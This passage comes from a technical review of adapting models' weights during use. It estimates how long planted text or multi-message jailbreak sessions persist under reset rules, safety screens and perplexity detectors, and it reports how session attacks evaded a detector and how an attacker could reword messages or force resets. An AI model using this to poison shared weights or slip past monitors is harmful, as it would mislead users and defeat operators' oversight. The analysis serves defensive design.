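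Saka also compared two ways of putting a rule into the weights. The rule was about sets of three whole numbers, and the model had to judge whether new sets obeyed it. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. After training on the text of the rule, the model could recite it but scored 0.50. Saka then put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgements on new examples, and trained an adapter to reproduce them without the rule. Across 100 games, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with this adapter and 0.84 with the rule in the prompt, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 both ways.

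So changing the weights worked as well as a line of text, but no better. Training helped more when it used correct answers. On CaseHOLD, a test of legal reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 69.0% correctly without help, 66.5% with worked examples in the prompt, and 77.5% after training on 1,024 correctly labelled examples. Training on its own answers instead lowered accuracy to 65.5%. For skill, the value of keeping weight changes depends on having an outside source of correct answers, which a company with expert reviewers might have and a general chat service mostly would not.

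A stronger update can also make a model worse at following its current instructions. When Saka trained the number rule at four times the learning rate, using correct labels, the score rose to 0.995, but the model's score for following a different rule in the prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59. An adapter trained this hard might keep applying a user's old preference after she changed her mind.

### Reusing updates from other people's questions

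Skill might also pass between users if many separate updates point in a similar direction. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates made for some questions help with others. Their hypernetwork takes one question and generates a LoRA adapter for it, with no gradient step at test time. They split each of their test sets, which cover subjects such as maths, programming, science and medicine, in half. The hypernetwork generated an adapter for every question in one half without seeing the answer. They then averaged all the A matrices and, separately, all the B matrices into one shared adapter, and used it unchanged on the other half.

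The shared adapter remained useful on questions that had not contributed to it. This supports the idea that updates from different people's questions have something in common, as Sui and colleagues found when they compared private adapters. But the questions within one test set are far more alike than the requests in a general chat service. Some of the benefit probably also comes from the hypernetwork's training on about 1.3 million examples before it read any test questions. The models had between 1 and 4 billion weights.

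Averaging would be easier to undo than a chain of gradient steps because each adapter comes from the base model and one question, so no update depends on an earlier one. If the operator kept every question's matrices, it could leave out a planted question and recalculate the average without repeating any training. With 100 questions in the pool, each supplies a hundredth of the average.

Another version of the hypernetwork limits an attacker further. It chooses the proportions in which to mix a fixed set of pretrained adapters instead of writing matrices. The shared adapter uses the average proportions. A planted question could then change the mixture but could not add anything that the original adapters lacked. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy, not resistance to attack, so these limits are inferred from the design and seem to be untested.

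### One person's style

The evidence that weights can pick up style comes mostly from single documents. In Saka's test on 20 books, a fixed Qwen3-1.7B model had a loss of 3.093 with a 2K-token window and 3.091 with a 32K-token window. Gradient updates with the 2K window lowered the loss to 2.922. Training on a book's text moved the model's predictions towards the book's vocabulary and manner, while showing the model more of the text did not.

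A reset at the end of each session would remove this adaptation, and people with short sessions would lose the most. In the same books, the adapted model led by 0.13 nats over the first tenth, about 3,200 tokens, and by 0.24 nats over the last tenth. Someone who sends ten 50-token messages per session provides only 500 tokens before the reset. Keeping each user's weight changes between sessions would let the model adapt to a week of these messages. This reasoning assumes that chat messages work like consecutive pages of a book, which these experiments did not test.

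Preferences that a person can put into words may not need weight changes. A note saying "keep emails under 100 words, no exclamation marks" is easy to store, read and correct. In the simulated homework sessions described earlier, text notes met each person's preferences about as quickly as private weight updates did. Weight updates may have an advantage for habits that are hard to describe, such as sentence rhythm, but no experiment here compares them with notes for one person's style over months.

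An operator could also keep a sample of the user's own writing, train on it at the start of each session, and delete the adapter at the end. A sample of 3,200 tokens would take 25 steps at 128 tokens per step. In Saka's runs, reading with updates took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as reading without them. With this method, a page pasted into one session could affect the next only if its text got into the sample, which the user could read and replace.

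## Periodic resets, partial resets and checks before a change is kept

An operator who wants to keep more than one session's learning, but not years of it, can clear the weight changes periodically, clear only some of them, or test each change before keeping it. Computer vision researchers developed most of the reset rules because image models that adapt for a long time often stop working. They designed the rules to keep models accurate, not to stop attackers, so the limits on content an attacker plants have to be worked out from the rules' formulas.

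### How an adapting image model collapses

An image model that adapts in use has no correct labels to learn from, so it trains on its own predictions. Tent, a widely copied method, adjusts the weights to make the model more confident in the labels it has just chosen. If the model mistakes a dog in fog for a wolf, the update makes it more likely to label the next foggy picture "wolf". Over many thousands of images, these errors add up until the model gives nearly every picture one of a few labels, a failure called collapse. *RDumb* also uses the term for any adapting model whose accuracy has fallen below that of the same model with fixed weights.

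Early tests hid the problem because researchers usually adapted the model to one kind of damaged picture at a time and started each test from the original weights. *RDumb* introduced a much longer test in 2023, called Continually Changing Corruptions. Each run has 7.5 million photographs with computer-generated damage such as noise, blur and fog. One kind of damage fades while another grows, as when fog turns to rain. The test keeps the damage at a level where a model with fixed weights scores about the same throughout a run, so a fall in accuracy comes from the adaptation rather than from harder pictures. The table gives average accuracy at three levels of difficulty, with nine runs at each.

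| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating only the mean and variance of each batch | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores random weights | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, which trains only on confident and varied predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which is ETA with a pull towards the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
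| ETA's training rule with a full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Of the leading methods that keep their weight changes, only EATA avoided collapse. But with a vision transformer, an image model with attention layers like those of a language model, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium level, below both fixed weights (42.0%) and periodic resets (50.2%).

CoTTA, the random restoration method described earlier, restored 0.1% of the weights after each update in this test, which halves an old change in about 693 updates. It still collapsed, so making old changes fade does not necessarily keep a model accurate. Collapse may also not show up in a short test. ETA scored 43.8% on an older benchmark a tenth as long, with no sign of collapse.

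### Resetting on a fixed schedule

*RDumb* proposes a full reset after every 1,000 updates. Each update uses 64 images, so a run takes about 117,000 updates and includes about 117 resets. By the earlier formula, a planted text can stay in the weights for at most 999 later updates, or about 500 on average.

In the invented service, a user who sends 20 requests a day reaches 1,000 updates in 50 days. If the service pools its changes and updates on every request, it reaches 1,000 updates in about seven minutes. If the weights are reset every 1,000 updates, one planted message would then affect about 1,000 answers, instead of the 600,000 in the example with a rollback after three days. But the service would also lose everything it had learned every seven minutes, which would remove most of the reason for pooling.

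Resets can lower accuracy even when they prevent collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard level. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, a fifth of the interval between resets. The resets still helped overall, because the same method reached 9.8% accuracy on that level with them and fell to 0.3% without them. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also found large drops after resets and adds that one interval is unlikely to suit every case.

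The reset interval that gives the best accuracy can be much longer than an operator worried about planted text would choose. Lim and colleagues tried several fixed intervals within their own method. Accuracy averaged over the three levels was 7.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates, 35.1% every 10,000, 35.9% every 20,000 and 34.8% every 50,000. With a reset every 20,000 updates, planted content could last 20 times as long as under the schedule in *RDumb*.

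### Resetting only when the predictions bunch together

Lim and colleagues replaced the schedule with a rule that watches for early signs of collapse. They call it Adaptive and Selective Reset. With ResNet-50, the main image model in their tests, it works as follows:

1. The program averages the model's raw scores for each of the 1,000 labels over a batch of images, then converts the averages into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀₀.
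2. It calculates the concentration, C = Σ p × log p. C is −6.9 if all the labels are equally likely and 0 if one label takes all the probability.
3. It compares C with a running average of earlier values, which starts at −6.2 and moves towards the newest value after each batch.
4. If C is above the running average, it restores a share r of the model's layers, where r = 0.5 + 20 × (C − running average), up to a maximum of 1.
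5. It then returns the running average to −6.2 and continues.

The program restores layers starting from the output end, because training on wrong labels damages the later layers first. With 15 layers and r = 0.5, it restores the last eight. If C exceeds the running average by 0.025 or more, it restores all 15.

The method also tries to recover useful learning after a reset. During each interval, it averages the adapted weights and estimates each weight's importance. At the reset, it mixes these averages into a long-term store, giving 90% weight to the store's old value and 10% to the new one. Later updates pull the important weights towards the store, so the model can relearn quickly when a kind of damage returns.

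In Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-Initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, the trigger is a different signal. They noticed that accuracy lasted longer if they reset the model just after it began changing its mind more often about the same images. Their program compares the predictions of successive versions of the model and calculates a smoothed score F, which counts changed labels more heavily when the model is confident in the new one. It resets when F has risen far enough above its lowest value, F_min. It then blends the original and adapted weights in every layer:

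W_new = λW_0 + (1 − λ)W_old, where λ = F/(F + F_min)

If F is three times its minimum, λ is 0.75 and the model keeps a quarter of its weight changes.

The next table compares the results of adding these rules to EATA. The first three rows come from Lim and colleagues and the last from the paper on blended weights.

| Reset rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
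| Full reset every 1,000 updates | 50.0% | 39.9% | 11.1% |
| Adaptive and Selective Reset | 50.4% | 40.8% | 16.2% |
| Blend of original and adapted weights | 51.4% | 43.7% | 12.7% |

The two adaptive rules improve on the fixed schedule, but the table is not enough to tell which is better, because results differ between laboratories. For example, EATA without resets scored 8.7% on the hard level in *RDumb* and 0.8% here. Adaptive and Selective Reset did best with another base method, ROID, reaching 51.4%, 42.8% and 22.2%, but it also raised the time per batch from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds.

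### How long planted content can last under these rules

Adaptive and Selective Reset sets no upper limit on the time between resets. In practice, resets probably come fairly often. If C stays near −6.9 and the running average moves 0.5% of the way towards it after each batch, the gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.005 in 1,000 batches. After that, a small random rise in C is enough to trigger a reset. The running average moves more slowly when the adapted model disagrees more with the original, so the real rate varies.

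Planted content can also survive a reset in the earlier layers, which the program restores only when C is well above the running average. For the vision transformer, the multiplier in step 4 is 0.1 instead of 20, so C would have to exceed the average by 5 to trigger a full reset. C's whole range is only 6.9, so the model's first layers would almost never return to their original weights. How much this matters for a language model depends on which layers it updates. End-to-End Test-Time Training changes only the last quarter of its blocks, so restoring the last half would undo all of its changes. Feng and colleagues' service trains its adapter throughout the model, so a partial reset would leave much of the adapter in place.

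Planted content can also survive in the long-term store. If a planted change is present for a whole interval, a tenth of it enters the store at the reset. The store loses half of that tenth over about 6.6 further resets, unless later updates put it back. But the store is meant to pull the weights towards their earlier values, so it may itself put the change back. An operator who wants a clean model has to clear the store as well as the weights.

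Much of what a model learns can survive partial resets. Lim and colleagues repeated the same four kinds of damage 20 times. With full resets every 1,000 updates, accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With Adaptive and Selective Reset, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%, and it still rose to 41.2% without the long-term store. The model therefore kept most of what it learned some other way, probably in the layers it did not reset, and planted content would survive the same way.

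With blended weights, each reset removes more than half of any planted content, because F is above F_min whenever the rule fires, which makes λ greater than 0.5. After five resets, at most about 3% of the original change remains. The time between resets again has no limit. The rule fires when the average slope of F since its minimum, k updates earlier, exceeds β/√k, where β is a small constant. F therefore has to rise by more than β√k in total. After 100 times as many updates, the required rise is ten times as large, so a slow change can go longer and longer without a reset.

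Other researchers disagree about whether keeping part of the adapted weights helps. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, reset the model whenever its confidence moved unusually far from its recent average, in runs of one million images at the medium level. Full resets on this trigger gave 44.2% accuracy, partial resets gave 41.7%, and the fixed schedule gave 41.6%. But in another test in the same preprint, partial resets that kept half of the adapted weights gave 44.3%, and the preprint does not explain the difference. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, also restore the original weights in full when their program detects a new kind of input.

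A gradual rule can have the same weakness as a trigger. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, a later version of their paper on recurring conditions, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) multiply the pull towards the original weights by how far the model's internal features have moved from their original averages, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the full pull removed 1% of a change per update, a change that moved the features only 0.1 along the scale would lose 0.1% per update, so its half-life would be about 693 updates instead of 69. Changes that move the features least therefore last longest, and a narrow planted preference is likely to be one of them.

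### Planted content that leaves ordinary answers alone

All the triggers described above depend on something unusual in the model's general output, so they may miss planted text that changes the answers to one rare question. For example, if the medicine in the planted sentence comes up in one request out of 10,000, only about 0.6% of batches of 64 requests include a request about it. Even in those batches, the other 63 answers are normal, so the concentration of the predictions and the number of changed answers would hardly move.

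This is reasoning from the formulas, as there seems to be no published test of these triggers against planted content. Mishra warns that the signals may be unreliable when someone has deliberately manipulated the inputs. The backdoored models in the earlier experiments of Souly and colleagues also kept nearly all of their ordinary test scores, so a trigger would have to detect a backdoor that barely affects those scores.

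An attacker might also trigger a reset on purpose by sending a pooled service many requests with the same answer. The model's outputs would look concentrated, and all users would lose what it had learned. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets improved accuracy in one of their tests, so the damage to an image classifier may be small. It could be larger for a service that needs weeks to learn its customers' problems. A fixed schedule avoids this attack because inputs cannot change when resets happen.

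It is also unclear whether these image results apply to text. In these tests, a model with 25.5 million weights updates about 53,000 of them and chooses among 1,000 labels. A language model's answers are naturally uneven, because some words are far more common than others and many customers may ask the same question on the same day. Someone would have to measure normal variation for each service before a trigger of this kind could work.

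### Screening text before the model trains on it

A reset limits the damage after the model has trained on planted text, while a screen is meant to keep such text out of the training. Feng and colleagues tested a screen on the attack sessions described earlier, using Qwen3Guard, a separate model with 8 billion weights that labels messages as safe or unsafe. It judged each of the first eleven messages on its own, and the service ended the session at the first one labeled unsafe.

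The screen stopped all 100 attack sessions before the final harmful request, on average at message 6.56. By then, the adapter had already trained on between five and six of the attacker's messages in a typical session. These updates do no harm if the operator deletes the adapter when the session ends. If the adapter instead accumulates updates for each user across sessions, the operator would also have to undo these earlier updates, which looked acceptable when they happened.

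Screening may work well against this kind of attack, because the messages that helped the attacker were harmful ones about the subject of the final request, which safety screens are built to recognise. Milder messages helped little or not at all, though only in the tests with four updates. If this pattern holds generally, messages that help an attacker would fail the screen.

Feng and colleagues wrote the messages before the evaluation and used them unchanged, whereas a real attacker could reword each message until it passed the screen. The screen also covers only one kind of planted text. A web page that recommends a painkiller contains no harmful request, so a safety screen would probably let it through. Catching it would take a different check, such as comparing the page's claims with a trusted source.

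Feng and colleagues don't report how often the screen wrongly flags ordinary conversations, and whether a service could use it depends on this rate. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, about 10% of eleven-message sessions would contain a false alarm. At 0.1%, about 1% would. Ending a tenth of all sessions would be unacceptable in most products, but the operator could answer a flagged message normally and leave it out of the training, so a false alarm would mean losing only one update. Nurses or security engineers would probably trigger more false alarms than other users, so their models would learn less from them.

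### Testing the weights after an update

An operator can also test the changed weights directly, whatever text produced them. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. The operator keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of an answer that complies. After an update, the operator measures how far the perplexity of each opening has fallen, D, and calculates

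d = average of D / standard deviation of D

A large d means that compliant answers have become less surprising across the whole list. The operator rejects the update if d exceeds a threshold. Antonelli and colleagues set this threshold separately for each model, between 0.56 and 0.91.

The detector was tested on four models that had trained for five steps on the attacker's examples. It caught every attack in the half of the data not used to set the thresholds, and it wrongly flagged at most 2% of updates on harmless examples. That is at most one false alarm in about 50 updates for each model, so the true rate could be several times higher. The harmless examples were general instructions and maths problems, not private conversations.

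Feng and colleagues then applied the detector to their session attacks on Qwen3-8B. At the published threshold of 0.77, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, including the 73 that succeeded. With a new threshold set on half of the sessions, it still flagged none of the attacks in the other half.

The formula explains much of this. If an update lowers the perplexity of a share q of the openings by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, then d = √(q/(1 − q)), whatever the size of the fall. If five of the 100 openings change, d is only 0.23, and it passes 0.77 only when more than 37 change. Antonelli and colleagues' attack weakened refusals in almost every category, so it changed much of the list. The session attack mainly affected the request it was preparing, and Feng and colleagues found that perplexity fell on average, but unevenly.

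Another version measured the change after every message and used the largest d in the session. At the published threshold, it flagged 80% of the attack sessions and 81% of 400 ordinary ones, so it did not separate the two. With a stricter threshold, it caught 6 of 50 attack sessions and wrongly flagged 5 of 200 ordinary ones.

The detector has also not been tested against an attacker who tries to evade it, though the session attack got past it without any attempt at evasion. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who guessed the private list, or trained on a similar public list to keep the perplexity steady, would probably succeed.

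An ordinary safety test would do little better against a narrow attack. The session adapter barely changed the answers to other harmful requests. A test with 100 assorted harmful requests would therefore find about two compliant answers, compared with one from an unchanged model, and that difference is too small to notice. A test with questions on the same subjects as the messages in the update would be more promising. A separate model could write the questions from the session's text, but nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

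### Holding changes until they pass

Both kinds of check are easier to use if new changes do not go straight into the weights the operator intends to keep. The operator can use two adapters, one permanent and one temporary. During a session, the model answers with the base weights plus both adapters, but only the temporary one trains. When the session ends, the operator screens the text and tests the result, then either adds the temporary adapter to the permanent one or deletes it. Existing systems do parts of this. The server built by Yang and colleagues holds each update as a candidate before committing it, though it checks ownership and not content. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release.

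Staging gives planted text a smaller reach if the check works, and the benefit depends on how often it fails. If s answers in the session use the changed weights, L later answers would use them after approval, and the check misses planted text with probability m, the expected reach is

s + m × L

In the invented service, s is 8 and L is about 600 for a private adapter that the operator keeps for 30 days. A check that misses 10% of attacks reduces the expected reach from about 608 answers to 68. For a pool with a three-day rollback, L is 600,000, and even a check that misses 1% of attacks leaves an expected reach of about 6,000 answers. An attacker who has a 1% chance of passing each time and tries 100 times has a 63% chance of passing at least once, unless the operator blocks accounts after a few failures.

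Two adapters that each pass the check may fail it when combined. If a user has one session open on a phone and another on a laptop, each session's temporary adapter starts from the same permanent one and is tested without the other. Their sum might push the weights out of the safety basin described earlier. The operator should therefore test the combined weights, and compare them with the base weights as well as the last approved version, because small approved changes add up.

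Testing also takes computation. The invented service has 20,000 sessions a day, so running the 100-question detector after each one would mean scoring two million short texts a day, or ten for every request. If the service pooled its changes overnight and tested them once, it would score only 100 a day. Waiting for approval also delays learning, because what the model learns in a Monday morning session is not available in the user's next session until the change has passed the check.

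There seems to be no published test of this arrangement against planted text. The table lists it with the other designs. The accuracy figures come from different laboratories and are for the medium level of Continually Changing Corruptions, where a model with fixed weights scores about 17%.

| Design | Reach of one planted text | Lifetime in the weights | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset every 1,000 updates | Answers given before the reset | At most 999 later updates | 38.9% |
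| Adaptive and Selective Reset | No fixed limit | No maximum, as early layers and the long-term store can retain it | 42.8% with ROID |
| Blend of original and adapted weights | No fixed limit | At least halves at each reset, with no limit on the time between resets | 43.7% |
| Full reset when confidence shifts | Answers given before the trigger fires | No maximum | 44.2% on shorter runs |
| Pull that grows with the model's drift | No fixed limit | Fades, but slowly for small changes | 22.6% |
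| Screening text before training | None if the screen catches it, otherwise unchanged | The same | Unmeasured, but the model learns nothing from wrongly flagged text |
| Temporary adapter with approval | The session's answers, plus later ones if the check fails | The session if rejected, otherwise set by the rule for the permanent adapter | Unmeasured, and learning arrives late |

An operator can combine a fixed reset schedule with any of the other designs. If the model is reset whenever its outputs look wrong, and in any case after N updates, planted content lasts for at most N − 1 later updates, even if the outputs never look wrong. This holds only if the scheduled reset is complete, covering every layer, the optimizer's averages and any store of earlier weights. For a private adapter with 20 updates a day, a complete reset every 600 updates would limit the effect of one planted page to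 about a month, even if the page passed the screen and the tests.
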